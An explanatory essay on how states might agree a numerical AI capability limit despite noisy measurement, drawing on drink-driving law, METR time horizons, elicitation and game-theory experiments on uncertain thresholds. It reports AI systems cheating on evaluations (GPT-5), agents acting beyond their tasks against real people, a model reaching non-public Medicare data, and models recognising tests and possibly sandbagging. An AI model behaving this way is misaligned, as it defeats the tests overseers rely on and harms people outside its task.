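# Agreeing on one numerical limit for AI capability between states when measurements are uncertain

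## What states would be agreeing on

A capability limit for artificial intelligence is a level of ability that governments agree no AI system should exceed, or should exceed only under agreed conditions. The idea borrows from older agreements, in which states set numerical limits on workers' radiation doses, nuclear warheads, emissions of greenhouse gases and ozone-destroying chemicals, and the speed of the computers their companies may export. In most of those fields, experts still disagreed about the right number when officials set it.

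A limit on AI capability is also harder to apply because testers can only estimate what a system can do, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. The scores are noisy, and the same system often does better months later, once people have learned to get more out of it with better prompts, tools, further training or more attempts. Researchers call that work *elicitation*. Two governments could therefore accept the same limit in good faith and still disagree about whether a particular system had exceeded it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in 2026 to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, but they have not announced a capability limit.

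### The drink-driving limit

Nearly every country has solved a small version of this problem by setting a blood-alcohol limit for drivers. Crash risk rises with each drink, and faster the more a person has had, but there is no blood-alcohol level at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous. Before 1967, British courts had to decide whether alcohol had impaired a driver, mostly from what a constable and a doctor had noticed. The Road Safety Act of 1967 added a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and a roadside breath test. A driver over the limit commits an offence even if they were driving well.

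The terms needed for AI all have a counterpart here:

- The *danger level* is the true level at which serious harm becomes likely. For an AI system it might be the point at which the system could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Nobody may know where it lies, and it may be a slope with no sharp point on it.
- A *capability threshold* is a stated level of what an AI system can do, at which some duty, restriction or ban applies. The road equivalent would be a rule about driving ability itself, such as a ban on anyone who cannot brake within a certain distance.
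- The *agreed limit* is the number the parties write down, 80 milligrams in the British case. It need not equal the danger level.
- A *stand-in measure* is something easy to count or measure that people use in place of the quantity that matters. Blood alcohol stands in for impairment. Breath alcohol then stands in for blood alcohol: the British breath limit of 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres assumes a ratio of about 2,300 to 1 between blood and breath, and the real ratio varies from person to person. The usual stand-in for AI capability is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.
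- A *safety margin* is the gap the parties deliberately leave between the agreed limit and their estimate of the danger level.

Scotland cut its drink-driving limit to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in 2014, while England stayed at 80. Sweden's limit is 20. Alcohol affects people in much the same way in all three countries, so most of the difference reflects how much risk each legislature would tolerate and how much it was willing to inconvenience people who had drunk a little. Limits also change over time. American states started in the late 1930s at the equivalent of 150 milligrams, then came down to 100 and, by the mid-2000s, to 80. Utah lowered its limit to 50 at the end of 2018.

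### Three separate questions

A limit raises three questions: where harm begins, where to put the limit, and how to tell whether someone has crossed it. Evidence has to answer the first. The second depends on evidence too, but also on what the parties would give up and how much risk they accept. The third is about instruments, procedures and who gets to run them. People often confuse the three, for instance by arguing that states cannot agree on a limit until scientists have found the danger level. The British Parliament set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers in 1967 without waiting for scientists to find such a level.

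Suppose a test of a dangerous skill is scored from 0 to 100. Experts think serious harm becomes likely somewhere between 70 and 90, and experience suggests that better elicitation can add 10 points to a model's score after its release. A government planning for the worst case would want a limit of 60, because a model that scores 60 today may later score 70. A government whose leading company already has a model at 65 would have good reason to push for 75, even if it accepted the same findings about where harm begins. If the two governments settle on 60, and two competent laboratories then score the same model at 62 and 57, they will need a rule about whose test counts, because more research on the harm won't tell them whether the model breaches the limit.

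An AI agreement could copy British practice on drink-driving, which separates the legal limit, the reading at which police prosecute, and unfitness to drive. For decades the police in England did not prosecute drivers whose breath reading was below 40, although the legal limit was 35, to avoid arguing in court about instrument error. The older offence of driving while unfit through drink also remains, so a driver who is under the limit but plainly incapable can still be charged.

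The wider the range experts give for the danger level, the larger the safety margin has to be. A larger margin restricts more systems that would never have hurt anyone, which burdens the companies and countries that own them.

### Why states might want a single number

A shared number makes duties comparable. Without one, each government promises to develop AI responsibly and then judges for itself whether it has kept the promise. If a duty starts at the same level everywhere, one government can ask whether it applied to a model in another country. A number is also easier to negotiate than a definition of "adequate safeguards". Negotiators who want 60 and 75 can settle on 67, but two definitions have no obvious midpoint.

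A numerical limit makes breaches easier to see, which was the reason for the 1967 Act. This probably matters more between states than within one, since disputes between states rarely go before a court that can summon witnesses and weigh their impressions. If the obligation is vague, a government that has broken it can say it interprets the obligation differently, and its partners can't easily distinguish cheating from honest disagreement.

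The most influential argument in AI policy is that governments worry that if they restrain their own companies, other governments won't do the same, so the laxest country tends to set the pace for everyone. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington, noted in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions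 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A common limit would remove the competitive disadvantage of restraint, because a state's rival would be giving up the same thing. This works only if each side can check that the other is complying. Otherwise, both governments will plan for the other to cheat, which leaves them roughly where they started. Much of the case for a single number therefore depends on whether anyone can measure AI capability well enough, and that is still in dispute.

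### Why they might not

One complaint about numerical limits is that they imply false precision. A blood-alcohol limit of 80 milligrams looks like a scientific finding, and many drivers wrongly take "under the limit" to mean "safe to drive". An AI limit of 60 would invite the same mistake about a model scoring 59, and the mistake would be worse because an AI score depends on the tester's skill. Governments can reduce the damage by publishing the margin and the error along with the limit, though people will still mostly remember the limit.

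Critics also object that any cut-off is arbitrary, because two nearly identical models can fall on either side of it and only one developer would face a ban. They are right, but a yes-or-no duty has to start somewhere. With a drink-driving limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, the difference between 79 and 81 doesn't justify treating two drivers differently, but the difference between 20 and 200 does, so the line has to fall somewhere in between. Several thresholds with gradually heavier duties would soften the jump, but negotiators would then have several numbers to dispute.

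The arbitrariness objection is stronger against having only one limit. Blood alcohol works as a single scale because driving generally gets worse as drinking increases. AI systems have many abilities, and a system that is mediocre at most things could be very dangerous at one of them, such as finding flaws in other people's software. A single limit on overall capability would miss that system. States could catch it by setting a limit for each dangerous skill, but they would then have to agree on which skills to include as well as the number for each.

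The strongest objection to a single numerical limit is that people build up to it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped cruisers at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The navies that signed had mostly been building smaller ships, but they promptly began building up to the cap. Japan and Italy then launched cruisers well over 10,000 tons and declared a lower figure. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had similarly evaded emissions limits, using software in its diesel cars that recognised an official test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal level of nitrogen oxides.

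An AI developer can game a numerical limit by stopping training just short of a compute figure and improving the model by other means, or by putting little effort into drawing out the abilities that an inspector will test. Gaming breaks the connection between the number and the danger, which was the reason for having the number. That makes it a more serious problem than false precision or arbitrary lines, which road law has tolerated for half a century without much trouble. The natural remedy is to measure something closer to the harm, but such measures are usually harder for a foreign inspector to check. Training compute is fairly easy to count but is a weak guide to what a model can do, while a careful test of dangerous skills is a much better guide but depends heavily on who runs it.

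### Where the United States and China stand

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, which the two countries have long disputed. Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

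Expectations for the Washington summit of 23 to 25 September were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI, which he calls super intelligence or SI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and adding that this was China's position too. His remark is hard to reconcile with The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), whose headline the same day described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs.

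China and the United States both published their results on 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three sentences on AI. They establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two things in a fact sheet, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use that term for AI. The Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only branding, but a treaty would have to name what it limits, and a limit on "super intelligence" could cover far fewer systems than a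 limit on "AI".

The summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to use the dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On 23 October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This was the closest any official Chinese remark came to a shared limit that autumn, though Wang mentioned no number or particular rule.

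Bessent gave the most specific American account on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The exchange on testing, if it happens, would bear on how to tell whether a system has crossed a limit, and two governments could usefully work on testing for years before they discussed where to set a limit. But this is the American description of the agenda, and China's public summary did not list testing, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

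The incident channel also needs a threshold, but neither government has made public what kind of incident would warrant an alert. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what should follow a message. The same article mentions that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether to alert Beijing in such a case. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. An alert rule is still easier to agree on than a capability limit, because officials can describe an incident that has already happened, while a capability limit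 requires them to judge what a system could do.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to communicate better on AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent described something firmer, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. AsiaOne quoted Bessent as saying in the same interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which are very different rules. A limit defined in words rather than numbers avoids having to measure capability, but someone still has to decide what "major" covers. Neither side had explained how the understanding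 would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The two presidents plan to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

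## How AI capability is measured and why the result moves

A capability limit is only useful if testers can produce a score to compare with it. Suppose two governments want to cap AI models' ability to find security flaws in other people's software. Their testers have to choose tasks, decide how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, mark the answers, and compare the results with those of skilled people. Two honest teams can choose differently at each step and report different scores for the same model.

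### From a model to a score

Testers choose tasks according to the harm they have in mind. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from the decision the test will inform, then work out who might do harm, which abilities those people lack, and at what level an AI system's help becomes dangerous. In its running example, the attacker is a software developer employed at a piece of critical infrastructure. The developer already knows how to program, so the test should skip general programming skill and measure whether the AI system can help with moving between machines inside the network while running malicious code. A government more worried about amateurs would need a different test.

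A single task can measure several things. For example, testers may give the model a program with a flaw that leads to a hidden piece of text, and count a success if the model submits the text. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory. With web access, it may look the flaw up. Testers can cut off web access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers are online.

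The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, gave agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) internet access in its cyber tests to match what an attacker would have. In a few runs, agents went outside their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls on internet access before resuming, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Scores from before and after that change may not be comparable, even for the same model.

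A model's measured capability depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and whether it must succeed once or every time. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a model that is right nine times in ten has only a 66% chance of being right four times running (0.9⁴). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between these two rules in 18 models, using 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related questions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and reached 100% when one success per family was enough. When they had to succeed every time, across repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

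How a treaty should score repeated attempts depends on the harm. Someone hunting for a flaw in a bank's software can try a hundred times and needs only one success, so the model's best performance matters most. Reliability matters more for an attack with twenty steps that must each work the first time. At 90% reliability per step, the whole attack succeeds about 12% of the time. Most published scores come from a single try, which doesn't measure either best performance or reliability very well.

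Testers also decide how much help the model gets. They can give it only the question, or add a code interpreter, a browser and a *scaffold* (a program that feeds results back to the model and lets it try again). techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists scaffolding as a key factor in raising results.

Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, but evaluators still have to decide how to treat cheating. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The score depends on whether evaluators count those runs as failures or discard them. When a computer can't check the answer, people have to judge the work, and their judgments may differ.

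### Time horizons

A score of 62% means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. METR therefore converts results into human working time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the time humans need rises. The model's *time horizon* is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

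In simplified form, a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks. If a treaty limited the time horizon without specifying a success rate, states could report this model's horizon as either 12 hours or 3 hours, depending on whether they used 50% or 80%.

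*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest results, published on 20 November. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

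That success is one reason measurement is getting harder. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so the best models were exceeding the range the test could measure. This made the estimates less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The model also solved so much of the test that its score was no longer a good measure of the upper limit of its ability.

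Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

Changing the test tasks also changes the measurement. Early in 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and its estimates of the pace of progress rose sharply, as *METR time horizons* noted at the time. The measured level of capability can shift too. At a doubling every 3.6 months, Cotra's estimate of 12 hours in early March would have grown to about 60 hours by late November, but METR's highest figure was 27 hours. The March estimate was imprecise and the November tasks were new, so the gap doesn't prove that progress slowed. But "a 24-hour horizon", written into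 a treaty in March, might have been a different limit by November.

### Random error

Suppose two governments agree on a test of 100 tasks and set the limit at 50% success. A model that truly succeeds half the time will usually not score exactly 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the model will score within two standard errors, between 40% and 60%, about 95% of the time.

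A model whose true success rate is 55%, which is over the limit, will still score 50 or less nearly one time in five. If the developer may retake the test after a failure and report the lowest score, the model has about a 45% chance of passing at least once in three tries. An agreement on the limit therefore has to specify how many retests are allowed.

Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Narrowing the range from plus or minus 10 points to 5 takes about 400 tasks instead of 100, and narrowing it to 1 takes nearly 10,000. Running the same 100 tasks many times averages out chance differences between attempts, but not the error that comes from which tasks were chosen. Similar tasks also reduce the error less than distinct ones. If the 100 tasks are 20 problems in five near-identical versions each, the range is closer to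 plus or minus 22 points.

Errors in the human times also affect the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures because METR had treated the human time for each task as exactly known. METR had few human attempts at some tasks, left out people who failed, and used rough estimates where nobody succeeded. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Adding more tasks would not remove that error, and a rival government could easily dispute a result on those grounds.

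### What a test stands for

Governments that accept a model's score on METR's tasks can still disagree about what it shows, because they fear what the model might do elsewhere and must infer that from the score.

Tests favour work with checkable answers. So does *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can tell success from failure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and might not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR has started testing such work. In one exercise, its researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models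 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, however, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 have improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the OpenAI ratio held for a 24-hour limit, that limit would correspond to about 44 minutes of OpenAI's everyday research work.

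Naam's conclusion that the charts mislead people about what AI can do seems too strong. His comparison relies on a second index to extend METR's numbers, and he acknowledges the objections that this index may be a poor choice and that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. More importantly, one figure describes self-contained tasks with clear answers, while the other describes messy jobs in which much of the work is finding out what is wanted. A government worried about automated hacking might reasonably care more about the first, since it is clear whether a break-in has succeeded, while one worried about AI that speeds up its own development would care more about the second.

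Better access to a company's data doesn't necessarily settle such questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. A foreign inspector would probably see less than METR did.

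*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) explains why AI capability is harder to measure than length or temperature. Testers have to infer capability, as psychologists infer intelligence from test items. AI systems also change with further training, and their performance depends heavily on context. On this view, what people count as capability depends partly on the measuring method they choose. The parties to a treaty need a shared procedure, just as nuclear negotiators needed an agreed way of turning seismic readings into explosive yields, but they can still sign one while disagreeing about what capability is.

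### Elicitation

Random error can raise or lower a score, but more work on elicitation almost always raises it, because evaluators don't adopt methods that get less out of a model. A score is therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate of what the model can do, since it reflects what one team achieved with a given amount of effort.

An early illustration is InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level. Google DeepMind researchers reported a score of 29% in 2024. Another team reported 72% that year, and in December the nonprofit Palisade Research reached 95% with ordinary prompting, tools and multiple attempts. The teams used different models, so the rise reflects both better models and better methods. Within a year, the 29% result greatly understated what AI could do in hacking.

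In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at AISI separated the effect of a larger token budget from the effect of a newer model. Tokens are word fragments, and the budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. The researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get them. Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

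Under a treaty that limits scores to 50%, a model that scores 40% at release would seem safely below the limit. If its score later rose by a relative 59% without further training, it would reach 64% and exceed the limit, even though the developer had told the truth and the inspectors had made no mistake. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody could withdraw it.

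Limits on training compute have the same problem, because they don't cover improvements made after training. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most such improvements they surveyed helped a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Inspectors are also likely to get less out of a model than the people they worry about. They may have a few weeks and a fixed budget, while thousands of users have years. The developer knows the model best and may prefer a low score. Inspectors can respond by spending more, asking the developer to show its own best result, or adding a margin for future methods. The margin is the simplest option, but its size is a guess, and 59% is only the largest gain from changing a single factor, in one field.

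### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that a model performs as well as it can when tested. Testers have begun to doubt this because recent models often detect that they are being tested, which OpenAI calls *eval-awareness*. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), such a model may give the answers evaluators expect and behave differently in daily use. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

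AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, not how much it can do, so this figure doesn't show that models hide their abilities. The concern for a capability limit is *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on purpose. A model that recognises tests this reliably would at least know when to sandbag.

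METR reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to METR's "assurance checklist" about the model also made METR more confident in its measurements. This is good evidence about one model in 2025, but reviewing a model's written reasoning depends on that reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

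Testers can train a model directly on the tested tasks, which makes deliberate failure harder to sustain. They can also build tests from realistic work. Both methods need deep access to the model, which a company may refuse to give a foreign government.

### Two years of negotiation

Arms control talks often take years. If METR's 3.6-month doubling held through a two-year negotiation, the measured horizon would rise about a hundredfold. The best public models would go from 27 hours to about 2,700, or about 16 months of full-time work for one person. Even if negotiators began by proposing a limit ten times higher than the best existing model's horizon, models would pass it after twelve months, halfway through the talks.

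A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to the size of the rise. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but could not test for one possible bias, that METR used stronger people on harder tasks, without METR's data. Changing the doubling time by 10% either way gives a rise of between about 67 and 170 times. According to Cotra, the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that slower pace would give a rise of roughly 11 times. Negotiators would face the same sensitivity to the doubling time on a smaller scale.

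A hundredfold rise in a model's time horizon does not mean a hundredfold rise in its ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so statements about how much better one model is than another have no firm meaning. The hundredfold rise is a forecast of the measured horizon, not of how much more dangerous the models would be, and the danger level would not have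 moved.

The measurement method might also stop working as tasks get longer. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 2,700 hours would require 270,000 hours of work, or about 135 years for one person working full time. Long before tasks reached that length, METR would have to estimate human times instead of measuring them, and negotiators would be arguing about the estimates.

Fast progress makes disagreements over measurement matter less. If two governments' readings of the same model differ by a factor of 2.3, the gap equals about four months of progress at this pace, so they would be arguing about whether models crossed the limit in March or in July. Four months would matter a great deal to the company that had to stop, but the dispute is much smaller than one over whether the limit should exist.

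### When careful testing is good enough

A limit requires less of a test than a forecast does, because testers only have to say which side of a line a model is on, not how far from it. Lewis is sceptical about scales but accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better at the underlying ability, which is most of what a limit requires.

Measurement noise matters only near the limit. On a 100-task test with a limit at 50%, a model that scores 15% is under, and chance could not plausibly change that. Even if better elicitation doubled its score, it would reach only 30%. A model that scores 90% is over. Testers could quickly clear the first model and stop the second, and save their money for the models in between. For those, they could run several hundred more tasks, bring in a second laboratory and spend heavily on elicitation. The range of doubtful scores would be wide, perhaps 25%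 to 60%, and a cautious treaty would treat every score in it as over the limit.

Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, closely tied to the feared harm, and easy to resolve, so that experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. They consider the last point crucial and want disagreements settled when the test is designed, not when a result comes in. For a treaty, this means fixing the number of tasks, attempts and retests, the tools, the spending per attempt, the treatment of cheating, and the margin for later improvements in elicitation before any particular model is being judged. AI companies have taken some of these steps for the thresholds in their own safety policies, but they can change the tests they set for themselves.

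A numerical limit works best for abilities like hacking, where a computer can check success and a test can closely resemble the harm. It works much less well for speeding up AI research, where even experts with unusual access to a company's records could interpret the same evidence differently. It also depends on testers being able to tell whether a model is trying to do well. On current trends, that assumption is the most likely to fail first.

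## How doubt about the danger level affects cooperation

Two governments that trusted the same test would still not know at what score serious harm becomes likely, and this doubt can prevent an agreement. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) argued that states can readily agree to avoid a catastrophe if they know where it begins and if avoiding it costs far less than suffering it. If they know only roughly where it begins, agreement normally collapses, even though every state would be better off with it. Barrett was writing about climate change, soon after governments had adopted the 2°C goal, but he thought the same reasoning could apply to space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

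### A known danger level

Barrett started from an experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each had €40 and ten rounds to pay into a common account. Players kept the money they had left if the account held at least €120 at the end; otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it.

If all six players pay €20, each keeps €20. If one pays nothing while the other five pay €20, the account reaches only €100, and that player keeps €4 on average (a 10% chance of €40). Everyone paying €20 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing course alone. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, because a single player with €40 can't raise €120. The players face a coordination problem, and once they settle on paying, self-interest keeps them there.

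Treaties are well suited to getting players to contribute to a shared target. Barrett considered a treaty under which six players each paid €20 to reach a target of €120. If one player left, the other five could cut their total payment from €100 to €84, because the leaver would still be willing to pay the remaining €36. The five would then keep €23.20 each and the leaver €4, so leaving would make a player worse off. Only half of the ten groups in the experiment reached the target, but players weren't allowed to talk to each other, which Barrett thought almost certainly explained the failures.

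### A danger level somewhere in a range

Suppose instead that states know only that the total restraint they need lies somewhere in a range, with every point in it equally likely. Let *W* be the width of the range and *X* the loss to each state if the catastrophe happens. A state loses *c* for each extra unit of restraint it provides. That unit also gives every state a small benefit *b*, such as slightly less ordinary warming, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

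Inside the range, one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, which is worth *X*/*W* to each state on average. A state acting in its own interest will provide the unit only if

*b* + *X*/*W* ≥ *c*

which is the same as *W* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*). If the range is narrower than *X*/(*c* − *b*), full restraint is stable, as it was with a known danger level. If the range is wider, each state saves more by doing a little less than it loses in added risk. That holds at every point in the range, so restraint unravels all the way down.

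Each state ignores the benefit of its restraint to the others. With *N* states, one more unit of restraint is worth *N* × (*b* + *X*/*W*) to the group, which can easily exceed *c* even when the benefit to the state restraining itself does not. The states are then in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by not restraining itself, whatever the rest do, though all would be better off if every state did. The formula also suggests that this dilemma arises in fewer cases for two states than for a large group, because a unit is worth only twice as much to two states together as to one of them, compared with ten times as much for ten states.

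A danger level that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range is a favourable case for cooperation, because the last unit of restraint removes as much risk as any other and leaves none. Expert estimates usually have tails instead of fixed ends, so the last few units remove almost no risk and a self-interested state will stop short of complete safety. Barrett found that it made little difference whether the tails were thin or fat.

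### The chip experiments

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the argument on students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each group had ten players, and each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group 5 cents. Each player also had a separate €20 that they could not spend, and lost €15 of it if the group contributed too few chips. Players first announced a nonbinding proposal for the group's total and a nonbinding personal pledge. They then contributed once, all at the same time.

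With these prices, *X* is 15, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.05, so the dividing line is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Suppose the number of chips needed lies anywhere between 100 and 200. If everyone buys all 20 chips, the group is safe and each player ends with €30. A player who holds back one €1 chip loses 5 cents in returns and adds one percentage point to the risk, which costs that player 15 cents on average. The player still gains 80 cents, but the group loses €2 to save €1. If everyone reasons this way, nobody buys any chips and each player ends with €16.

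Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, their first paper on the game, that groups were almost certain to succeed when they knew the danger level, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it lay. When players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups averted the catastrophe. When the number could be anything from 100 to 200, nine groups were certain to suffer it and the tenth reduced the risk by only 7%.

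Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested whether behaviour changed at the dividing line given by the formula. They ran five versions of the game, each with 100 students, keeping the average target the same and varying the range.

| Chips needed | Width of range | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avert catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
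|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | 0 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As predicted, groups stopped succeeding between range widths of 10 and 20. In the 145-to-155 game, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the danger. In the 140-to-160 game, no group had any chance. Promises also became less reliable as the range widened, which matters because treaties depend on promises.

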